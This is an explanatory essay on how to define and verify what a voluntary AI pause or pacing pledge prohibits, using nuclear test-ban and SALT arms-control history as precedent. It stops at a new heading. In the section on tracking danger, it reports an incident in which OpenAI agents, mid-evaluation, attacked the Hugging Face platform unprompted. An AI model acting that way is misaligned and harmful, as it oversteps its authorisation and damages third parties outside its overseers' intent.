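# Defining what a voluntary AI pause prohibits so that compliance can be checked

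## What a pause pledge has to specify

A voluntary AI pause is a promise by a company or government to stop a named AI development activity for a set time or until some condition holds. Nobody compels the promise, so its value to others depends largely on whether they can check that it is kept. Since mid-2026, AI companies have talked more about pacing, which means slowing development without stopping it. Under either kind of promise, a company can stop or slow some of the many activities that "AI development" covers while continuing or even speeding up others.

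Suppose Company A and Company B both announce a six-month pause on the same day. Company A stops starting large training runs, but it keeps improving its existing model, releases two better versions, and uses them for research on its next run. Company B stops releasing models, but it trains a much larger one and uses it only in-house. Each company has kept its word as it understood it, yet each can accuse the other of cheating, and an auditor would have no written definition of the pause with which to settle the dispute.

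This ambiguity has already arisen in practice. The leaders of the biggest AI companies endorsed slower development in September 2026, but Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that it was not yet clear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) was still asking in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* which concrete steps pacing requires.

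### Where a restriction can bite

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, goes through roughly six stages. Researchers begin with experiments, training many small models to compare designs, data and methods, and using the results to predict how a large model would turn out. In pretraining, the large model then learns to predict a very large body of data. This has usually been the biggest single job, with tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a capable assistant or agent, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well.

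During evaluation, staff and outside testers measure what the model can do and how it misbehaves. Internal use means the developer uses the model for its own work, including AI research. This can start well before release, or happen without any release. Release means giving customers access to the model or letting anyone download its weights, the numbers that training produced.

Each stage has at least one activity or quantity that a pledge can limit, called a unit of restriction. Several of these units are amounts of compute (computing work), measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or chip-hours.

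| Stage | Unit a pledge could limit | What stays free if the pledge limits nothing else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments | Chip-hours spent on research; named kinds of research | Scaling up methods that researchers have already found |
| Pretraining | Starts of training runs; FLOP per run; pretraining loss (how badly the model predicts unseen text) | More post-training of existing models |
| Post-training | FLOP, if the count includes this stage | Better tools for an existing model, and more computing time per task |
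| Evaluation | Score on a capability test | Research that has not yet shown up in a score |
| Internal use | Use of a new model for AI research | The same research with older models |
| Release | Date or conditions of access for customers | Everything the company does in-house |

In practice, the stages overlap. A developer usually has several models at different stages at once, and it can post-train one pretrained model repeatedly to produce a series of releases. The stages also form a loop, because developers use finished models to help with experiments for their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If that is right, much of the speed now comes from developers' internal use of their models,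 which a pledge about training runs or releases limits only indirectly.

### The parts of a checkable pledge

The pledge "Until 30 June we will not start a pretraining run above 10²⁶ FLOP" leaves a lot unspecified, even though it sounds exact. It does specify an activity (starting pretraining), a unit (FLOP per run) and a threshold, the value above which it prohibits the activity.

A pause pledge has to specify whom it binds. If it says only "we," it is unclear whether the pledge covers training done by a subsidiary, by a cloud provider on the company's behalf, or by a partner that licenses the model back to the company.

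What counts as starting a run is also unclear. A company could launch its run the day before the pledge takes effect. It could also train a model with 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, save it, and call the next 0.8 × 10²⁶ a new run. The finished model would have used 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although neither run crossed the threshold. The drafter can prevent this splitting by counting all the compute used to train a model and its ancestors, but must then decide whether to include post-training.

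A pledge needs to define the end of the pause as carefully as the beginning. An end date is easy to check but unrelated to whether the danger has passed. A condition, such as outside evaluators confirming that certain safeguards work, is a better guide to that, but somebody has to judge when the company has met it. Under either rule, an overhang of unused chips, methods or models can build up and allow a fast jump in capabilities when the pause ends. For example, a company that spends the six months preparing can start its biggest training run ever on 1 July.

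Most drafters will want exceptions, such as for safety research or repairing security flaws. Each company will decide which of its own work qualifies, and it has an interest in interpreting the exceptions broadly. Capabilities research, which makes models more able, is the hard case because the same experiment can also make them safer.

The pledge should also specify which records the company keeps as evidence of compliance, who may see them and how soon. Verification usually starts with a declaration, a party's own statement of what it has and does, which a verifier then tests. The verifier might be an auditor, a rival company, a government or an international body.

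Finally, the pledge has to name someone to settle disputes. If the company makes the final decision, the other parts of the pledge constrain it much less. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised this concern about pacing in general, asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself and noting that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow.

### Five questions for any unit

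Most of these parts need only careful drafting. Choosing the unit is harder, because it determines what a verifier must look for and what a company can do instead. Five questions help compare the candidate units.

1. Can an outsider observe it? Anyone with an account notices a release. A large data centre is hard to hide, but seeing its buildings and power lines does not tell an observer whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers. Research ideas leave almost no outward trace.

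2. Can a verifier measure it, and with what error? Suppose 30,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 100 days. At full speed they would do about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Real training achieves only a fraction of full speed, and if the verifier can say no more than that the fraction lay between 30% and 50%, the total lies between 0.8 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁶. With a threshold of 10²⁶, the verifier cannot tell whether the company kept its promise.

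3. How closely does it track the danger? One of Amodei's two stated worries is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, in the middle of an evaluation, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone having asked them to. A ban on releases would not have prevented an attack that began in a company's own tests. A cap on FLOP tracks danger only as far as bigger runs make more dangerous models, and the link weakens as researchers learn to get more from the same compute.

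4. What substitutes does it leave free? Substitution means reaching the restricted result by an activity that the definition does not cover, as Company A did by improving its old model. Some substitution is harmless, if the substitute is slower or safer. The drafter needs an estimate of how much of the lost progress a determined company could recover.

5. What secrets does checking expose? A count of chip-hours gives away a company's scale and spending. A check on kinds of research could give away the methods themselves, which are worth far more to a competitor. How much this matters depends on the verifier: a company may show an auditor under contract what it would never show a rival or a foreign government.

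An activity that does well on some of these questions tends to do poorly on others. Release does well on observation and secrecy but poorly on danger and substitution, while research is close to the source of the danger but very hard to monitor.

### The promises of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wanted the option of slowing down but did not call for a pause. By 29 July they numbered more than 1,200 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, 2026). On 12 September Amodei published his essay on pacing, and within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed its direction. Amodei committed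 Anthropic to accepting "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). On 29 September President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

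None of the Accord's commitments prohibits a development activity. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a deliberately light one-page pact built on "four layers of controls and auditing". The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* gives the wording of the layers. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they do what their developers intend) during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this. The closest the Accord comes to a prohibition is requiring each company to ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, which limits how models behave rather than which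 models the company may build. A signatory could therefore comply with all four layers and still begin its largest training run yet.

The commitments are also voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories left open turning the steps into law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In December the companies agreed to have an internal monitoring team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

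The Accord has named parties, a source of evidence and some deadlines, but no restricted activity, unit or threshold. Amodei's definition of pacing has a similar gap. Companies would take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm this, but evaluators can't measure adequate time. The access could still be useful, because auditors and evaluators who already work inside a company would be well placed to check a pause pledge if the company made one.

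### Objections from both sides

Some of the people who talk most about pacing think an outright pause would be a mistake. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can teach them a great deal, so Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But stopping would forgo large benefits, in medicine for example, and might hand the technology to authoritarian states. On this view, the United States and its allies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, objects even to slowing down, because it lets adversaries catch up. Berkowitz reports that Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without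 waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would show the campaign to be a bid for favourable regulation or an election-season ploy.

The argument about China affects how long a pause can last and who must join it. If anything, it also strengthens the case for precise terms, since a company that fears losing its lead will want to see that its rivals have stopped. Precise terms also matter for Sacks's dare, because nobody can tell whether the companies have met it without an agreed meaning of "pace".

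The opposite complaint is that only a full stop is enough. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 50 km/h does not remove the danger and the driver has to stop. Häggström calculates that Anthropic's 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research would delay progress by 84 days over six generations of models, even if nothing advanced during the waits. Amodei has proposed a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, but would not adopt it alone. Häggström holds that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do, and supports a proposal called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA).

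Much of this dispute is about whether developers can make AI safe while they continue to build it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so it is worth slowing down to gain time. In Häggström's analogy, the driver cannot see the edge, so no speed is safe. If Häggström is right, a pledge that restricts only one stage of development is badly inadequate, however well drafted. But a pledge to stop completely would still have to specify whether the company may keep serving customers with its existing models, fix a security flaw through further post-training, or run experiments on how to control the models it already has.

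## Nuclear test bans: deciding what counts as a test

Since 1958 governments have repeatedly agreed to stop or limit nuclear testing, and each time someone has had to decide what counts as a test. The voluntary moratorium of 1958 to 1961 did not define "test". The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 restricted where a country could set off a nuclear explosion, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited its size. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, but its negotiators chose not to define "nuclear explosion".

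### A moratorium without a definition

The United States stopped testing on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in November. Each government had made its own announcement, so they had no shared text to interpret. They were also negotiating a treaty, and documents collected by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that much of the argument was over US and British demands for international inspection.

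Safety experiments were the difficult case. In a nuclear weapon, chemical high explosive squeezes uranium or plutonium until a chain reaction runs away. Designers wanted to be sure that an accidental detonation at a single point in the explosive, as might happen in a plane crash, would release no appreciable nuclear energy, or yield. At the time, they could find out only by trying it. A safe design would have essentially zero yield, but an unsafe one might release the equivalent of tons of explosive. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US weapons programme, already listed these trials separately. In *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*, written shortly before the moratorium, McCone asked President Eisenhower to approve a set of "nuclear firings" plus up to seven safety tests.

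In June 1959 two designers at the Los Alamos laboratory reported that several weapons in the stockpile, or about to enter it, might not be safe in this sense. According to *Hydronuclear Experiments*, a Los Alamos history (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), redesigning the weapons seemed to require nuclear tests, which the moratorium ruled out. The laboratory therefore proposed "hydronuclear" experiments, which used the weapon's explosive but far too little fissile material for a nuclear explosion in the usual sense. Each firing would use slightly more material than the last, until instruments detected a multiplying nuclear reaction.

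When the moratorium began, nobody had discussed whether it covered experiments this small. Eisenhower approved them on the understanding that no yield would exceed that of one pound of high explosive. On 29 December 1959, he told the public that the United States would continue "laboratory-type experiments" during the suspension, but did not describe them. Two days later, the laboratory's director was told in a message that this type of experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test". Thorn and Westervelt mention no consultation with Moscow.

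Los Alamos carried out 35 hydronuclear experiments, the first on 12 January 1960, and the Livermore laboratory did a smaller number in Nevada. The largest Los Alamos yield was equivalent to four-tenths of a pound of high explosive, less than one five-millionth of a one-kiloton explosion. Most of the experiments never reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself.

Thorn and Westervelt argue that none of the experiments was a nuclear explosion. They acknowledge that there was no official definition and suggest that an explosion is nuclear if it releases at least about as much fission energy per gram as high explosive does. This definition is reasonable, but they proposed it a quarter of a century after the experiments. At the time, the party bound by the pledge interpreted it in secret and in its own favour, and the experiments went almost unnoticed outside Los Alamos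 until Eisenhower's science adviser mentioned them in a 1976 memoir. One well-informed opponent of testing then defended them by saying that they had no nuclear yield, though some did.

The exemption for hydronuclear experiments had safety value. Los Alamos used the results to modify one weapon. When a bomber later crashed at Palomares in Spain, the high explosive in one bomb detonated, and Thorn and Westervelt write that a significant nuclear explosion would have been over a thousand times more likely without the modification. The experiments were a poor substitute for full-scale testing because they contribute almost nothing to the design of new weapons of the kind then entering service. But they helped keep a testing team together, which proved useful when the moratorium collapsed. The Soviet Union abruptly resumed full-scale tests on 1 September 1961. Such a series takes preparation,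 which neither side had promised to forgo.

### Restricting where

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground tests legal. It was relatively easy to check because it restricted where explosions could take place, rather than their size or purpose.

The negotiators did take care to ban nuclear explosions whatever their purpose. They prohibited "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", and the last five words were meant to cover "peaceful" explosions, such as those for mining or digging canals. *Article I*, part of the US State Department's later analysis of the comprehensive treaty, explains that any nuclear explosion can have military benefits, so a country could otherwise have tested weapons and called it engineering. The equivalent for an AI pledge with an exception for safety research would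 be to prohibit the activity whatever the company says it is for.

A second clause deals with underground tests that leak. It prohibits an explosion that "causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country that conducts it. A neighbour can check this from its own side of the border. But the clause sets no minimum amount, so whether a leak counts depends partly on how sensitive the neighbour's instruments are. Underground tests sometimes leaked. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) describes Baneberry, a 10-kiloton explosion in Nevada in December 1970 that accidentally released radioactive dust into the air.

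The United States and the Soviet Union each accused the other of breaking the clause. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), prepared for the US Congress, describes these as merely technical violations if the treaty is an arms control measure, because a leak brings no strategic advantage, but as material violations if the treaty is meant to protect the environment. The parties had never settled which purpose came first, so they had no agreed way to judge how serious the breaches were.

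The larger weakness was substitution, since both countries continued testing underground. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the test limits then in place had not prevented new types of warheads and bombs.

### Restricting how large

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to each peaceful explosion. Neither treaty had been ratified by the late 1980s, but the United States and the Soviet Union both said they were complying. In March 1987 the Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit.

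Even the kiloton was imprecisely defined. It was originally the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, but there are several kinds of ton, and measurements of the energy in a gram of TNT range from about 900 to 1,100 calories. Both countries settled on 10¹² calories, but that definition didn't specify how quickly a bomb had to release energy for that energy to count. The Office of Technology Assessment found no generally accepted rule.

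The bigger problem was measuring yield from thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists take the height of the first waves to arrive, called P waves, divide it by the duration of one wave cycle, take the logarithm and correct for distance. The result is the magnitude, *m*. Explosions of known size then show how magnitude relates to yield *Y* in kilotons:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

The Office of Technology Assessment gives an equation of this form, with an added correction for the test site, but the US government kept its constants secret. Evernden and Marsh published constants for large explosions at the Nevada test site: log₁₀ *Y* = 1.25*m* − 4.95, or *m* = 3.96 + 0.80 log₁₀ *Y*.

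A legal test of exactly 150 kilotons in Nevada therefore has a magnitude of 3.96 + 0.80 × 2.18, or about 5.70. The same explosion at the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, produces stronger distant signals, because the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the P waves' energy, while the old, cold rock under Kazakhstan transmits it well. Suppose the difference is 0.35 units of magnitude, a value the Office of Technology Assessment used in checking Soviet compliance. Distant stations would then record 6.05. An analyst who puts 6.05 into the Nevada formula gets log₁₀ *Y* = 1.25 × 6.05 − 4.95 = 2.61, or about 410 kilotons, so the legal test appears to be nearly three times the limit.

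The estimate depends heavily on the correction that the analyst subtracts first:

| Site correction subtracted | Magnitude used in the formula | Estimated yield of a true 150-kiloton test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.05 | about 410 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 5.85 | about 230 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 5.70 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 5.60 | about 110 kilotons |

The last row shows how the verifier could miss a violation. If the true difference is 0.35 and the analyst subtracts 0.45, a 200-kiloton test appears to comply.

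The US government made no correction until 1977, when it adopted 0.20. People who suspected Soviet cheating saw this as an excuse. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the Carter administration adjusted its assumptions to avoid a confrontation, turning apparent violations of around 300 kilotons into compliance. Evernden and Marsh thought the correction was too small. They argued that evidence available in 1977 already pointed to at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk, and that officials had settled on the lower figure "by bureaucratic fiat".

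The physical evidence favoured a larger correction. Surface waves mostly bypass the hot rock under Nevada, so they provide a partly independent check. Evernden and Marsh found that uncorrected P waves gave yields three to four times higher than surface waves did for 33 Soviet explosions. A correction of 0.35 to 0.45 removes a discrepancy of about that size. The yields remained somewhat uncertain. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's estimates for the largest recent Semipalatinsk tests averaged about 175 kilotons. Other seismologists, using 0.35 and differently processed magnitudes, estimated an average of about 153 kilotons for the six largest.

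### Why a threshold needs a method and a margin

Even a perfect site correction leaves random error. The Office of Technology Assessment describes this error with a "factor of uncertainty". If the factor is 2, the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. At that factor, a country that conducts 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons has a 92% chance that at least one will measure 225 kilotons or more.

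Depending on the method used to estimate yield, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same method to US tests, about the same number came out above the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that statistical studies found the overall pattern of Soviet tests consistent with compliance. That pattern seems to be much stronger evidence than any single estimate, and it undermines the 1987 charge against the Soviet Union.

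Random error in yield estimates helps a cheater less than the size of the error suggests. A Defense Department official told the Senate that a test measured at 150 kilotons might, with 95% probability, have a true yield as high as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading because a 300-kiloton test has less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and the chance of this happening three times in a row is about 1 in 64,000. A country cannot control the direction of random error, but an error in the site correction shifts every estimate the same way, so a country that knows about it can exploit it repeatedly.

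To allow for random error, the verifier needs a margin above the limit. If it alleges a violation whenever an estimate exceeds 150 kilotons, it will wrongly accuse a country testing at the limit about half the time. If the method has a factor of uncertainty of 1.3 and the verifier waits for an estimate of 195 kilotons (150 × 1.3), each test at the limit has only a 2.5% chance of triggering an accusation. With a factor of 2, it has to wait for an estimate of 300. Even at 2.5% per test, 20 such tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so the verifier should also look at the series as a whole. A margin won't fix a wrong site correction, so the parties also have to agree on a measuring method and calibrate it for each site.

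A promise to stay below a number needs a stated way of measuring it, a higher number at which the verifier will allege a violation, and a procedure for results in between. The Office of Technology Assessment compares this to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, where police ignore a radar reading of 58.7 but give a ticket above 65. By the same standard, the verifier would need an estimate of 180 to 190 kilotons to conclude that a violation had probably occurred. The two governments had agreed to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as grounds for consultation, not as violations. That understanding covered explosions larger than the bombs' designers had predicted, but it did not settle how to measure their size.

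The treaty's protocol provided for exchanging geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions from each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The US Senate declined to ratify partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough, which held back data that might have removed that doubt. US officials also came to require more precise measurements. In 1974 they had accepted a factor of uncertainty of 2, but by 1987 the accepted figure was 1.3. Many people suspected that the 1.3 figure was adopted because a new American method, CORRTEX, was said to achieve it.

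CORRTEX measures a test's yield at close range. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it expands. How fast the cable is crushed indicates the yield. The method requires foreign staff and equipment at the test site, which raises worries about spying. The Office of Technology Assessment expected ordinary seismology to be just as accurate once the Soviet site had been calibrated with a few explosions of known yield.

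In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its test site. A new protocol in 1990 gave each side the right to measure the other's larger tests at the test site. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence spent more than two years studying the monitoring and counterintelligence questions that the treaties raised. Both treaties entered into force in December 1990, sixteen years after the two countries agreed on the threshold.

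For a compute threshold on AI training, the fraction of full speed that a company's chips achieve plays the same role as the rock under a test site. If the assumed fraction is wrong, a margin will not correct it, but a training run that both sides measure could.

### Restricting everything

Under a total ban, any confirmed nuclear explosion is a violation whatever its size, but the parties still have to decide which experiments count as tests, a question Los Alamos faced in 1959. During the Carter administration's negotiations with Britain and the Soviet Union over a comprehensive ban, US agencies argued at length about which experiments it should allow. Thorn and Westervelt report that the agencies settled on underground experiments with explosive yields of up to 100 pounds.

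The same argument resumed in 1994. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports the allowances the nuclear powers sought in private. The United States wanted 1.8 kilograms, the limit it already used to judge whether a warhead was safe against accidents. Britain wanted about 45 kilograms, Russia 10 tonnes, and France 100 to 300 tonnes. China declined to name a number, though others thought it would favour around 500 tonnes if there had to be one.

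These differences partly reflected what each country could do without testing. France had not yet perfected its computer simulations. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, China feared that it lacked the technology for very small experiments. It pressed for a ban on any weapon test "which releases nuclear energy", but wanted to keep peaceful explosions legal. Each government favored a definition that suited its own needs, and AI companies might do the same if they negotiated a shared threshold.

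Negotiators adopted none of the proposed yield limits. After the outcry over French testing in the Pacific, France announced on 10 August 1995 that it would accept a truly comprehensive ban, and President Clinton committed the United States to zero yield the next day. According to the Acronym Institute, the Pentagon had recently been urging an allowance of 500 tons. Zero was the only figure that gave no country a bigger allowance than another, which may be why negotiators accepted it.

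The treaty text does not mention zero yield. The NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) notes that Article I repeats the 1963 wording without adding a definition. The zero-yield reading rests on the negotiating record, as the Arms Control Association explains. According to the State Department analysis that the White House sent to the Senate with its *Letter of Transmittal* (1997), the United States thought a technical definition of a nuclear explosion was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. Negotiators would have had to word it to exclude many activities that release some nuclear energy and that the United States intended to continue, including running reactors, firing lasers at fusion fuel and conducting "subcritical" experiments, in which explosive compresses plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

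"Zero yield" therefore allows some release of nuclear energy. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2015) sets out the US position that subcritical experiments comply because they cannot produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States conducted 28 of them between 1997 and 2014. By that standard, the hydronuclear experiments of 1960 and 1961 would be legal today, except for the few that went past criticality.

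The drafters were more precise about who is bound. A government must not carry out, cause, encourage or take part in a nuclear explosion anywhere, and must prevent others from conducting one in any place it controls. The State Department's *Article I* analysis gives the example of a government that supplies a corporation with money and technology to carry out an explosion on its behalf. Similar wording in an AI pledge would cover training by partners and cloud providers.

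The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty deliberately leaves out preparations for a test. Germany and Sweden proposed banning them, which would have let inspectors act before an explosion. Other delegations objected that preparations were too hard to define and too expensive to verify, and the United States also wanted to remain able to resume testing if it ever withdrew. The Soviet Union's return to testing in 1961, after a voluntary moratorium, shows the risk of leaving preparations unrestricted.

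### Why zero is hard to verify

When the limit went from 150 kilotons to zero, the dispute shifted from the size of a test that both sides knew had happened to whether a test had happened at all. Every detection system has a threshold below which it misses explosions or can't distinguish them from earthquakes and mining blasts. The zero limit prohibits explosions far below that threshold, including experiments that release less energy than a stick of dynamite.

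A cheater can make a test harder to detect by "decoupling", which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that it pushes less sharply on the rock. The Office of Technology Assessment assumed that this could weaken the signal by a factor of 70. An explosion of about three kilotons might then register at magnitude 3, a level at which chemical explosions are common. In 1988 most experts thought that a good network inside the Soviet Union, with strict treaty constraints, could monitor a limit of around five kilotons, but that monitoring became much harder below one or two kilotons. Detection has improved since, but seismometers cannot show from a distance whether a contained experiment stopped just short of criticality or went just past it.

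Whether this matters depends on what a country can learn from explosions that small. The Office of Technology Assessment said a total ban could still be worthwhile if its benefits outweighed the significance of undetected violations. The limited usefulness of hydronuclear experiments supports that view. The argument is weaker for a decoupled explosion of hundreds of tons, which is in the range where France and the Pentagon wanted tests to remain allowed.

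In May 2019 Robert Ashley, then head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said in a speech that Russia was probably not observing its test moratorium in a way consistent with zero yield. Russia denied it. In early 2026 the United States accused China of secretly conducting a decoupled test in June 2020. China called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and an attempt to fabricate excuses (Singh 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, Reuters). The treaty cannot settle either dispute yet. It provides for on-site inspections, but no country can demand one until the treaty enters into force, which it has not done in the 30 years since it opened for signature.

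Washington has also tried talks, detection research and proposals for site visits. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report of quiet talks with Beijing about its arsenal, and *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026) adds that US officials asked China to answer the testing allegations. On 30 September, the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of low-yield tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the allegations against China. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that a week later the administration was also pressing for such visits. If they extend to test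 sites and allow instruments close to the experiments, they could provide evidence about very small yields that distant seismometers cannot.

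## Weapon limits and voluntary suspensions: which definitions held

Limits on missiles and suspensions of nuclear work cover activities that go on for years, so they raise different questions of definition than a ban on nuclear tests, which are over in an instant. How far can a country modify a missile before it counts as a new one? Does making centrifuge parts count as enriching uranium? Is a rocket that carries a satellite a missile? Governments answered or postponed these questions in five cases between 1972 and 2022. In four of them, at least some of the promises were not legally binding, and a voluntary AI pause would not be either.

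### What counted as a "heavy" missile

In May 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a US-Soviet treaty on missile defences and a five-year freeze on offensive missiles. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), which set out the freeze, barred both countries from starting to build more fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July. Most of these launchers were underground silos, which satellites could count. Each country could still put better missiles in its existing silos.

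US negotiators worried that the Soviet Union would use this freedom to replace small missiles with much larger ones. Article II therefore prohibited converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones, but it defined neither word. The Soviet delegation had refused an American request for a definition. On the last day of the talks, the US delegation announced that it would treat as heavy any missile "having a volume significantly greater than that of the largest light ICBM" then in service. The Soviet side made clear that it disagreed.

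The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, a missile large enough to worry US officials. The United States raised the matter in early 1975 but could cite little except its own statement. In a July 1979 report, reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the State Department conceded that the SS-19's size did not violate the agreement.

SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), finally defined a "heavy" ICBM as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed by the date of signature. Throw-weight is the weight of the warheads, the devices that aim and release them, and any decoys. This definition was much clearer, but the United States had put it off until after the SS-19 was in service, so the disputed missile counted as light and raised the threshold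 for "heavy".

Another vague phrase in the 1972 agreement worked better because both governments committed to a number for it. The two sides had promised that silo dimensions would not be "significantly increased". The US ambassador proposed that this meant an increase of no more than 10–15%, and the Soviet minister replied that this matched the Soviet understanding. They still hadn't settled how the limit applied when both diameter and depth changed. Widening a silo by 15% adds about 32% to its volume (1.15² ≈ 1.32), while widening and deepening it by 15% adds about 52% (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). SALT II removed the ambiguity by limiting the increase in volume to 32%, however a country divided it between diameter and depth.

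An AI company that promised not to train a model "significantly larger" than its current ones would repeat the mistake made over heavy missiles. A rival could announce its own definition of the phrase, but the company would not be bound by it.

### Settling disputes in private

SALT I also created the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise questions about compliance, including ambiguous situations. The commission had no judge and could not issue rulings. Its proceedings were private unless the US and Soviet commissioners both agreed to publish them. Robert Buchheim, the US commissioner, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in September 1979, after 15 sessions, that this privacy had made the exchanges fairly candid and had contributed substantially to the commission's success.

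In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that a Soviet air-defence radar was tracking ballistic missiles in flight. The treaty on missile defences prohibited testing air-defence equipment for that role. The Soviet Union denied any such testing and pointed out that the treaty did not restrict radars used as instruments on a test range. The activity stopped soon afterwards.

The commission also dealt with delays in dismantling. By early 1976 the Soviet Union was supposed to have dismantled 51 old launchers to make room for new ones on submarines, but it had not finished dismantling 41 of them. It admitted this before the United States raised the issue. It promised to finish by 1 June and accepted a US demand that no more of the new submarines begin sea trials until it had, and it kept both commitments.

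Some of the complaints were about American conduct. The 1972 agreement prohibited deliberate concealment that impeded verification, but exempted "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". Since 1962 the United States had put shelters of 300 or 700 square feet over its Minuteman missile silos to protect them from the weather. In 1973 it began using shelters of about 2,700 square feet, which the Soviet Union called concealment. The United States maintained that the shelters were lawful, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. SALT II then explicitly banned shelters over silos if they impeded verification.

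In these cases, a private forum let a government change what it was doing without admitting that it had broken its word. AI companies that joined a common pause might want such a forum for the same reason. But outsiders cannot tell whether the parties have resolved a problem or agreed to ignore it. The US government partly dealt with this by informing several congressional committees of any specific understandings that the commission reached.

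### Five per cent of an undisclosed weight

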